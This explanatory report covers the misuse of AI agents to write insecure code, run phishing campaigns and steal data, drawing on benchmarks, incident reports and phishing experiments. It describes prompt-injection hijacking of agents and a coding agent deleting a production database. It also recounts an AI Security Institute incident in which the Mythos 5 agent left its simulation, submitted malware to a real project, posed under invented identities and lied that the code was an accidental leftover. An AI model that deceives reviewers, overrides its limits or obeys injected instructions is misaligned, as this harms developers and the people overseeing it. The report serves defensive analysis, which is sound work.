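# Misuse of AI agents to write vulnerable code, run phishing campaigns and steal data

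## What is an AI agent, and what counts as misusing one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is anything the model can act through, such as a command line, a browser, a mailbox, a code repository or a database. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move information between systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

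People have also used agents for harmful work, which this section describes using a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as read another customer's records. Phishing is sending messages that pose as legitimate to get the recipient to click, sign in or grant access. Spear phishing tailors the message to one particular recipient, using facts about that person. Exfiltration is copying data out of an organisation without permission. The victim may not notice, because the original data stays in place.

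A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service, including an AI model, at the key owner's expense. A session token is proof of sign-in that a browser keeps so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. Anyone who copies one of these can pose as its owner. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that investigators traced most intrusions by suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters to compromised credentials.

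### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, gives the model the user's goal and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as a search of an order database. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the model outputs its next request. This continues until the model outputs a final answer or a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps, ends the run. The model only produces text, some of which the scaffolding turns into actions such as querying a database or sending an email.

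In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguish agents from workflows, where programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model chooses each step, uses the last result to check progress, and may pause to ask a person. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives much the same description and adds that a system may contain several sub-agents and run with little or no human oversight. Definitions differ on borderline cases. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their index only if it could work with limited supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

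What an agent can access depends on its credentials. To read a mailbox, it needs access that the owner has granted, and the mail server may be unable to tell the agent from the owner. An agent with the sales director's credentials can open whatever the sales director can. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a person or an agent only the access that the task needs.

Many agents also load saved instructions at the start of every session, so users need to set preferences such as coding style or the tone of customer letters only once. Criminals use this feature too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who kept preferred working methods in a file of saved instructions for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A year later, Anthropic described an espionage operation it labelled GTG-20006 (it gives GTG numbers to groups it has observed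 misusing AI). The person behind the phishing in that operation intervened mainly to revise the saved instructions, and the agents did most of the rest.

### One refund, two kinds of software

Suppose a customer complains that a shop charged her twice. An employee with a chatbot can paste in the complaint and get back a polite apology, but still has to find the order, confirm the double charge, issue the refund and close the ticket. A customer support agent of the kind Anthropic describes has tools to do all of this. It looks up the order history, finds the two charges, checks the refund rules, issues the refund, updates the ticket and sends the reply. If it had found two separate orders instead, it would have asked the customer about them.

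The same tools work equally well for harmful purposes. Someone in control of the agent could have it refund purchases that never happened or copy every customer's order history, and could leave it running overnight. With only a chatbot, a person would have to carry out each step. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly.

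Misuse is hard to recognise from any single action. An agent looks up an order in the same way whether the user's purpose is honest or dishonest. Such a request is dual use, meaning it can be legitimate from one person and harmful from another. This is why definitions of misuse depend on intent.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means deliberately directing an agent to do harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort AI risks partly by who has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) likewise covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents.

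Both definitions come from AI development and need a small adjustment for companies that use agents but don't develop them. For these companies, the employer's permission matters at least as much as the developer's terms of service. An employee who has the company's agent send the customer list to a private address is acting against the employer, whatever the model's developer intended.

Careless use can put company data where it should not be, as theft does, but without the intent. News Times' *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026) covers the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report, which found employees submitting source code, images and structured data to AI tools. Someone who pastes code into a chatbot to get help with it is trying to do their job, so training and a decent approved tool will help prevent such leaks, though they will do little to stop a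 thief.

In hijacking, the attacker is a third party and the user is innocent. The attacker places instructions in content that the user's agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent acts on them. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. It works because models receive the user's request and the email's contents as the same kind of text and do not reliably tell them apart. OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in a workplace assistant that attackers could exploit without the user clicking on anything. It describes how hidden prompts turned such assistants into "silent exfiltration engines".

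An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker being involved. The security vendor Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this could be a mistake or misalignment, depending on what the system "knew", which an outsider can rarely determine. NIST puts such behaviour in its own category, separate from hijacking, and its request for comments sets aside the misuse of agents for cyberattacks as a different subject.

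Sources use different terms for misuse, which makes their counts hard to compare. OWASP, for example, has a category called "tool misuse" for agents that use legitimate tools destructively, whether or not a person wanted them to.

Real cases can also fit several categories, as Shah and colleagues warn. A financially motivated, Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment. This exposed the credentials stored there, including the vendor's API keys for several AI models. According to Anthropic, the actor then used those keys for further intrusion attempts against the vendor and unrelated targets. The first step was hijacking, while everything the actor did with the stolen keys was misuse.

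### Who gives the instructions

The simplest misuser is an outsider with an account. The person behind the August 2025 extortion of at least 17 organisations was one, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned the accounts after discovering the operation. A ban is less effective when the person can easily return. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts through automated pipelines, exploit free trials and cycle through accounts. Others may not need an account, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where its developer can't monitor it.

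Other outsiders use stolen access. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys for a month. Anthropic points out that such keys can be resold, let attackers work at someone else's expense, and provide cover, since the activity appears under the name of the key's legitimate owner. The cover ought to worry companies most, because a firm whose key is stolen can look responsible for an attack on a stranger as well as paying for it. The stolen access that fraudulent resellers sell comes most commonly from customers who accidentally left keys in public code, apps or websites.

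An employee or contractor needs to do less than either kind of outsider to misuse a company's agent, because the agent already has working credentials. The U.S. AI Safety Institute raises the possibility of insider misuse at organisations that develop models, and suggests logging what staff do with the model and limiting how many of them can access it. The same reasoning applies to any company that gives an agent access to its files.

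Published cases of this kind are scarce. Anthropic's 2026 report lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but not employees who turned their employer's agent against it. That may reflect where Anthropic looks as much as how often such misuse happens, since an employee's requests come through a paying customer's account and resemble ordinary work. The North Korean workers Anthropic described in 2025 resembled both outsiders and insiders. They used Claude to get hired at large US technology companies under false identities, which gave them an insider's access, but according to Anthropic they used that access to do the job and collect the salary.

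### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the public information about misuse comes from AI providers, whose investigators can see what an attacker asked for on their own service and what the model did in response. They see less of what happened to the victim. For example, Anthropic could report only that ShinyHunters affiliates claimed to control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Providers also can't see activity on rival services or on privately run open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that its cases probably reflected patterns across all leading models, which is plausible, but Anthropic can't confirm it from its own data.

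The bigger problem is how cases are selected. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. The cases therefore show what people have managed to do with agents, but not how often, and the share of them that involve phishing is not evidence of the share of all misuse that does. Larger samples have the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic says these were "just a subset" of its bans, the ones with enough detail to assess, which probably favours long, elaborate operations over brief attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group, by contrast, reports that attackers most commonly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

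Attackers sometimes leave a server unsecured, and researchers who find it may be able to read the instructions to the agent and the agent's output without a provider's selection or summary. Such logs can also reveal the use of models that nobody monitors. But they come from careless attackers, so they may not show how a disciplined intelligence service works. Anthropic found, for example, that one ShinyHunters affiliate had exposed the address of a staging server and several access tokens. A log may also include false claims of success by the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of more than 100 experts, lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems.

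Incident investigators work from the victim's systems. They can establish what the attacker took and how, but often cannot see whether AI was involved. When Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a criminal group's code for exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, its analysts concluded with "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Google's Gemini, and they did not name another. An attacker who tidied up the code first would have left fewer such signs. The same uncertainty affects industry statistics. News Times quotes the security company CrowdStrike as reporting that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025. The figure depends on which groups the company counts as AI-enabled, and it does not measure how many of those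 attacks would have happened without AI.

Uplift is the speed, scale or depth that an attacker gains from AI. Measuring it requires comparing the same task with and without AI, which only controlled experiments can do. Their weakness is that they can be unrealistic. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that testers may lack a real attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, and that a faithful imitation could be dangerous or unethical. It adds that an inexpensive early test may suggest a dangerous capability that more rigorous and realistic tests do not confirm. Experiments can also underestimate the danger. Shah and colleagues caution that a determined attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did, so a team that fails to get harmful work out of a model has not shown that nobody can.

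## Can agents be directed to write software with hidden weaknesses?

Agents will write harmful code on request, and they often write insecure code without being asked. Researchers have measured these unintended weaknesses thoroughly, but there are few published cases of someone deliberately using an agent to weaken a product. Most known attacks involving coding agents had simpler aims, such as stealing a credential or deleting files.

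### One missing check, four possible origins

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to build a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes the page and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the software. The page checks that the visitor has signed in, but not that the requested invoice belongs to them, so any customer could read another customer's name, address and purchases. The reviewer notices and asks for the missing check.

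The reviewer now knows about the flaw but not how it got there. The agent may have accidentally left out a check that nobody had mentioned. The developer may have told the agent to leave it out, hoping to collect customer data later. If the shop's software is open source, anyone can read the code and propose changes, so an outside contributor may have submitted the page. Or a third party may have hijacked the developer's agent, and the developer passed on the malicious change unknowingly. The code could be identical in all four cases, but the evidence for each is quite different.

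| Origin of the flaw | Evidence from experiments | Evidence from real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends it | Strong: many studies, same direction | Moderate: reports of flawed software, but no reliable overall rate |
| A developer asks for it | Moderate: models write openly malicious code, which is not quite the same thing | Weak: AI-written malware, but no clear case of an employee weakening a product |
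| An outside contributor submits it | Weak: one unplanned demonstration | Moderate: malicious submissions by an agent in 2026, aimed at access and credentials |
| A third party steers the developer's agent | Moderate: high success rates, mostly for one type of flaw | Weak: an attack on a coding assistant, aimed at deletion |

### How often the flaw is an accident

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding current test, turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. Each task describes what the software should do and never mentions security. Hidden tests check that the agent's code works and replay a known attack against the running program. Six agents were tested. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of attempts produced working code, but only 16.4% to 25.1% produced working code that also withstood the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the highest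 rate of working code that withstood the attack, at 25.1%.

The agents did best on memory safety, such as checking that data fits the space reserved for it, where 34.3% of attempts worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control, which includes the shop's missing check, and 0.7% for flaws that expose information. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents include the checks that any good code needs, but rarely work out policies that the specification doesn't state, such as who may see an invoice.

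Every task comes from a place where developers had already made a security mistake, and the selection favoured hard cases, so these percentages don't estimate how much agent-written software is vulnerable. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original public code from memory, including the vulnerability. New software has no flawed original to reproduce, so the benchmark may exaggerate how often agents would fail on it.

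Other benchmarks also show a gap between working and secure code, but its size varies. On SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks, *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.01% of tasks and the security tests on 28.49%. On BaxBench, where models build the server side of web applications, the published result for Claude Opus 4.5 is 56% both correct and secure. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports 61% from a small rerun. An older model scored more than twice as high on BaxBench as the best model did on Wu and colleagues' tasks, so a company should not treat any single score as a measure of the model alone.

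The security company Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives a similar figure of 56% for models that generate code without working as agents, barely up from 55%. Models have become much better at writing code that works, but the security of their code has improved less.

Asking agents for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added sentence asking for an implementation without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of attempts that were both working and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of them, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best result was 46.2%, from GPT-5.6-Sol. These agents evidently had security knowledge that they did not apply by default, but even with the reminder, most attempts did not produce code that was both working and secure.

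Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment by DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning tools. The experiment came closer than benchmarks of isolated tasks do to the way a development team adds one feature after another. Three agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini) each built a children's allergy tracker and a racing game from realistic specifications without security guidance. Of their 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one vulnerability, and DryRun counted 143 security issues in all. Broken access control appeared in both applications from all three agents, mostly as sensitive or destructive functions that anyone could use without signing in.

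DryRun used its own scanner and has a commercial interest in finding many flaws. The figure of 143 also doesn't describe the finished products. The final scans of the six completed codebases found 53 issues in total, and the allergy application had nine before the agents started. The total is less informative than the fact that different agents made the same mistakes. If three unconnected agents all leave out permission checks, then when a reviewer finds one missing, the obvious first explanation is a common agent mistake rather than a deliberate weakness.

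Agents can also create weaknesses while setting software up. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) tested one agent with five models on 93 set-up tasks, such as installing components and configuring databases, and analysed more than 12,000 actions. Only about 1.8% of actions were insecure, but about 21% of runs included at least one. The most common problem was exposing sensitive information, for example by writing a database password into a script. Others included giving every user full control of a file and running a downloaded program without verifying it.

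The share of runs with an insecure action depends heavily on the length of the runs, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to make a mistake. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had almost the same rate of insecure actions, at 1.86% and 1.91% of all actions. But Claude 4 Sonnet took more than twice as many actions, and 26.9% of its runs included an insecure one, compared with 16.1% for GPT-4o.

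Kozak and colleagues used an AI model to find the insecure actions. On 500 actions that people had labelled, it caught 61% of the insecure ones and raised no false alarms, so the 21% figure is probably an undercount. Most of the insecure actions it missed were ambiguous, since a shortcut that would be dangerous in a live system may be acceptable in a test environment. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

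The volume of code in real projects adds to the problem. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify?* that coding agents can introduce risks in important files faster than human reviewers can keep up.

### Why the tests pass

A functional test checks that software does something it should. For the invoice page, a test might sign in as a customer, request that customer's invoice and confirm that it arrives. The flawed page would pass this test. Somebody would have to think of writing a different test, one that signs in as one customer and requests another's invoice, to expose the flaw. Developers can usually write down everything the software should do, but there is no obvious limit to the things it should never do.

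Wu and colleagues traced one such failure from start to finish. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a component that imports uploaded archives. It wrote the component and 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and expanded its checks to 33. It tested conscientiously for damaged files but did not test for malicious ones. The component passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it would run commands embedded in a malicious upload.

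Code can fail functional tests because it is more secure. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, some code written to stricter security requirements failed because it rejected passwords shorter than eight characters, and the test used a five-character password. An agent or developer who cares only about passing the test would relax the rule.

More ordinary maintenance work yields much lower rates of vulnerable code. *When “Correct” Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined fixes that resolved the reported bug and passed every test in the project. With one simple agent and no interference, 4.3% to 6.0% of these fixes contained a vulnerability, depending on the model. With two agents with more elaborate designs, the range was 0% to 4.1%. One of the four AI models under test also judged whether each fix was vulnerable, so small differences between these figures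 mean little. The study measured four types of flaw, far fewer than Wu and colleagues covered.

So when an agent writes code that works, the chance that the code is insecure might be a few per cent for a routine bug fix and well over half for a feature that depends on an unstated security rule. The invoice page is more like the feature than the bug fix.

### When a developer asks for the flaw

Developers sabotaged their employers' systems before AI agents existed. *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* (Cluley, 2025) describes the case of Davis Lu, who had worked for the manufacturer Eaton since 2007. After the company reduced his responsibilities, Lu planted malicious code that was on its network by August 2019. A developer with Lu's motive could now direct an agent to write such code, and so could fraudulent remote workers who obtain access to company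 code. There seems to be no clear published case of anyone using an agent to plant a subtle weakness in an employer's product.

That absence is hard to interpret because it has two plausible explanations, and nothing published measures their relative importance. Cases may go unrecorded, because nobody discovers the flaw or because the company that discovers it treats it as an ordinary bug. Cases may also be rare, because an employee who already has access to customer data can often copy it directly, which would be simpler than weakening the software and returning later.

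People have used agents to write overtly harmful programs. Check Point Research recovered development materials for VoidLink, a malware framework, and concluded that a single developer had built it using a commercial AI coding product. The developer directed and reviewed the work while an agent did most of the implementation. This was deliberate misuse of a coding agent, but VoidLink was malware from the start, so the developer did not have to hide harmful code from colleagues who believed they were reviewing ordinary software.

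In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that an AI agent might install as tools, each with one of 13 harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting files or using up computing power. With four commercial models, the average cost of a working malicious tool ranged from $0.013 for GPT-4o to $0.033 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' safety training did not prevent success for any of the 13 behaviours. The cost figures exclude the researchers' labour and the cost of getting a victim to install a tool.

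Hu and colleagues then ran six scanners on 1,300 of these tools and on 5,727 real tools to which they had added malicious code. VirusTotal, a service that pools many antivirus scanners, missed all 1,300 standalone tools and between 98% and 100% of a sample of the altered ones, depending on the type of malicious behaviour.

Combining all six scanners, and raising an alarm if any of them did, caught far more of the altered tools, missing between 0.5% and 21.5% depending on the behaviour. But it also flagged more than half of the harmless software projects in every category, and over 80% in one. Hu and colleagues point out that this partly explains its success with the altered tools, since the scanners would have flagged many of the originals anyway. Because malicious tools are rare outside experiments, a company that relied on such alarms would mostly be investigating harmless software.

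One scanner designed for agent tools raised almost no false alarms. It missed no more than 7% of the harmful standalone tools in four categories, including those that sent data straight to an outside server, but at least 91% in each of the other nine. A clean result is therefore good evidence only about the behaviours that a scanner detects reliably.

The experiment bears only indirectly on hidden weaknesses, because a vulnerability, unlike a malicious tool, does no harm until someone exploits it. Still, if safety training fails to stop requests for openly malicious code, it is unlikely to stop a request to omit a permission check, which a developer building a quick prototype with made-up customers might also make for a legitimate reason.

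### When a stranger submits the code

Open-source projects accept code from strangers. InfoQ (2026) reports that in February 2026 an account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running Claude Opus 4.5, exploited this. It targeted seven code repositories and ran its own code on the systems of five, including the widely used security scanner Trivy. At another project it stole a credential that let it change the code and approve contributions.

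The monitoring company Datadog found malicious submissions from the same agent in two of its public repositories and reports that the campaign validated its existing controls. Because Datadog was a target, its account does not rely on the attacker's description of itself. The account describes an agent designed to attack automated development systems, which suggests misuse by its designer, whose identity and purpose remain unclear.

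Hackerbot-claw's submissions attacked the systems that build and test software. They could succeed before anyone approved the change, so they did not depend on a reviewer overlooking a subtle flaw. The stolen credential could have let the attacker insert a weakness afterwards, but the case is not a documented example of hidden flaws reaching users.

Agents can get ordinary code accepted, too. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent using the name Kai Gritun that opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks in February 2026. Several major projects accepted its contributions, and it cited them when emailing maintainers to ask for paid work. TechNadu does not report any malicious code, but a record of accepted work has traditionally been a reason to trust a contributor, and an agent can build one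 quickly.

### The AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the developers' safety filters and left the agents connected to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

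In the most serious run, Mythos 5 looked for a way to solve the challenge outside the simulation. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had wrongly connected a real developer with the simulated target. The agent sent that developer's open-source project a pull request with code that would install malware, and used invented identities to press for its approval.

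Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. The agent changed the code and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing, while a second account it controlled vouched for the contribution. Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request.

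This was unsanctioned behaviour rather than misuse, because AISI wanted the agents to solve a simulated challenge and never instructed them to deceive anyone, although it had not told them to leave real people alone either. In some runs, incorrect instructions made the task appear impossible by legitimate means. AISI could not establish when the agent treated its targets as real, and the agent's written reasoning contained evidence both for and against.

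The incident still demonstrates a capability that someone might want to misuse. An agent researched a project, wrote a malicious contribution and argued for it in public over several days without a person directing each step. The attempt failed, the agent ran in a configuration that the public cannot buy, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, AISI considered several cases close calls because human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented success. One run is not enough to estimate how often such an attempt would work, particularly against a maintainer without someone like Demir to help.

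### When a third party steers the agent

Besides the pull request, the same AISI agent left hidden instructions for the developer's own coding agent. This hijacking attempt also failed, but experiments suggest that coding agents can be susceptible to such attacks.

Peng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model on bugs that each could fix without interference. When they exposed the agents to a third party's instructions, between 18.1% and 62.9% of attempts produced a fix that passed every test but contained a vulnerability. Without the instructions, the figure never exceeded 6.0%.

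Most of the increase comes from one type of flaw, placing sensitive information in a file that others can read. For the three other types, which would let an attacker run commands, alter database queries or insert code into a web page, success rates were usually below 10% and often zero, though the highest was 27.4%. The results therefore do not show that a third party can make agents introduce any weakness on demand. The AI judge adds some uncertainty, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

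A general instruction to write secure and private code helped only a little. For the information-exposure flaw, it reduced the attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3% with one model and from 19.0% to 17.9% with another. Vulnerable fixes still appeared when the agent's earlier steps came from a clean run, so companies need to inspect the finished code as well as monitor those steps. Peng and colleagues attribute this result to the effect of the attack's instructions on the model's internal state, though they did not examine that state directly.

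In the best-known real attack of this kind, a hacker compromised the official extension for Amazon's coding assistant Q and planted instructions to erase users' files and disrupt their cloud systems (Fortune, 2025). The incident shows that an outsider can get instructions into a coding agent that many developers trust, but it provides no evidence about whether agents can be directed to write subtle flaws. Such flaws would be harder to notice and so less likely to make the news.

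### Inferring intent from a missing check

The reviewer at the online shop may wonder whether the missing check was deliberate. The reviewer can't tell from the flaw alone, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that agents submit 10,000 changes to the shop's software in a year, each of which needs a permission check. In 10 of them, someone wants to plant a weakness, and all 10 lack the check. The other 9,990 are honest, but agents forget the check in 20% of them, or 1,998. Reviewers would find 2,008 missing checks, of which 10 are deliberate, so a reviewer who accused the developer of sabotage every time would be wrong 99.5% of the time.

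A missing check is still weak evidence of malice. All of the malicious changes lack the check, compared with 20% of the honest ones, so finding the flaw multiplies the odds of malice by five. That raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. If agents forgot the check in 80% of honest changes, the flaw would multiply the odds by only 1.25. If they forgot it in 2%, about 1 missing check in 21 would be deliberate. A missing check will therefore become stronger evidence of intent as agents get better at security.

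The starting odds matter just as much. Suppose the changes came from unknown outside accounts and 1 in 10 was malicious. If agents still forgot the check in 20% of honest changes, 10,000 changes would include 1,000 deliberate omissions and 1,800 accidental ones, so about 36% of the omissions would be deliberate. The same flaw therefore deserves more suspicion when it comes from a stranger than from an established colleague, although an accident is still more likely in both cases.

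Other evidence can be more useful than the code. Suppose the shop logs what developers tell their agents, and the log contains an explicit instruction to leave the check out. If 9 of the 10 deliberate omissions followed such an instruction, but only 1% of the accidental ones did (because the developer meant to add the check later, for example), the reviewer would face 9 deliberate cases and about 20 accidental ones. The probability of malice would rise from 0.5% to about 31%, which is enough to justify talking to the developer but not yet accusing them. A record of what the agent read could also reveal a third party's instructions and clear the developer.

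Honest contributors almost never submit a program that installs malware, so once Demir had seen what the code did, he had good grounds for rejecting the claim that it was an accidental leftover. But agents routinely leave out permission checks, so a missing one is little evidence of intent. The reviewer should have it fixed whatever the cause, and look into intent only if something besides the flaw suggests it was deliberate.

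## How well do phishing campaigns run by AI work?

AI-written phishing emails that use facts about the recipient attract more clicks than generic ones and cost a few cents each. In a large university experiment, about one in ten recipients clicked on them, compared with one in four for emails an expert wrote by hand. The 54% click rate often cited in the press comes from a group of 26 volunteers and is not a general rate. In real operations, agents now do much of the work around the emails, such as researching targets and setting up websites, but the published accounts don't include success rates.

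### The university experiment

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The university already ran phishing exercises for its staff, and the experiment was part of one. The links led to a page that explained the exercise, and the researchers counted clicks without recording who clicked.

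The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address. For 4,010 people, or 51.8%, they found public information such as a staff page. Language models summarised this information for 3,310 of them and wrote each person an individual email. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100 by hand from the same information, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each email. The remaining 4,331 employees, most of whom had no public information that the search could find, received one of two generic messages: a password notice written by a person, or a staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

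The system that wrote the personal emails was a workflow rather than an agent, because the researchers had fixed the order of its steps. It ran from the address to the finished email without human help, but the researchers read every email before sending it and removed four as inappropriate.

| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
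| Personal, written by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for the AI's personal emails, which they calculated by dividing clicks by emails sent. They calculated the other three rates from emails delivered, which would make the rate for the AI's personal emails 10.4%.

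Generating emails for all 4,010 people with public information cost about $120, or just under 3 cents each, including web searches and rented computing time. Each email took about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor. An attacker would pay about 30 cents per click, not counting the cost of sending the emails. The researcher's handwritten emails were more than twice as effective, but writing 3,310 of them at seven minutes each would take 386 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. An attacker targeting one executive might well spend the seven minutes, but AI-written emails are more practical for targeting a whole workforce.

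### What the personal details added

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. But everyone who received a personal email had public information online, whereas most recipients of the generic emails had none. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails they received, compared with 3.6% for people without it.

The second of those rates comes from 600 people who had public information about them, but whom the researchers deliberately sent generic emails. In this fairer comparison, the AI's personal emails did about 1.8 times as well as the generic ones. The 5.9% is only 32 clicks on 547 delivered emails, so the true ratio could reasonably be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.5.

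Even this difference may be partly due to the emails' subjects rather than the personal details. The personal emails were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password or a survey. Some staff may find a conference more interesting than a survey.

The researchers also grouped recipients by the length of the AI's profile of them, as a measure of how much public information it had found. People with short profiles clicked on 12.7% of the AI's personalized emails and people with medium ones on 12.1%, but those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. That last group clicked on generic emails almost as often (10 clicks on 183 emails, or 5.5%).

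Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the models handled the information. With only a few facts, the models repeated them directly, which produced short, focused emails. When given more material, they paraphrased, dropped details and drifted off the subject, so the emails felt less personal. But the measurements behind this explanation show only small differences. Of the emails to people with the longest profiles, 70% shared almost none of the profile's most frequent words, compared with 65% of the emails to people with short profiles, who clicked twice as often.

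Academics with a large public presence probably receive many genuine invitations from strangers and ignore most of them, which may be a better explanation. They did not seem much more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues did, though 10 clicks are too few to be sure. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, having little information online did not protect employees, because a few facts from a staff page were enough for the AI to write an effective email.

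### Why the true rate could be higher or lower

Some features of the experiment probably reduced the number of clicks. A week before the first phishing emails, every participant received a notice about the exercise, with training material and advice to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had received no such warning clicked more often. The university also trains its staff regularly, so a company that doesn't might see more clicks.

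The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, partly to protect employees' privacy. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The expert had the same information as the models and wrote emails by hand that got more than twice the click rate, which suggests that the AI-written emails could be much more effective.

One reason to expect fewer clicks in a real campaign is that the researchers arranged for the spam filter to let all their emails through, which a real attacker can't do. The wording alone probably wouldn't have got the emails caught, because the university's security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 when exposed to them. But a real campaign also has to use senders and web domains that filters don't already block. Czybik and colleagues note that the names of their invented senders would have reliably identified the emails as phishing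 once somebody had noticed the pattern.

For these reasons, their description of the result as a lower bound is too strong. A real attacker could use better models on people who have had no warning, but the filter would block some of the emails, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The experiment also took place at one university, where emails from unknown academics are ordinary. The emails and click rates could be quite different in a factory or a law firm.

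Clicks were also the only outcome measured. In a real phishing attack, a victim who clicks the link usually still has to type a password, approve a sign-in or install something, and some people stop there.

### Two experiments with very different rates

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, appeared in a journal in February 2026 and describes a much smaller experiment from 2024, with 101 participants in four groups. In the control group, which received ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% both for emails written by human experts and for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending.

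These percentages correspond to 3, 13, 14 and 14 people, in groups of 24 to 26. With so few participants, one more click changes a rate by about four percentage points. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

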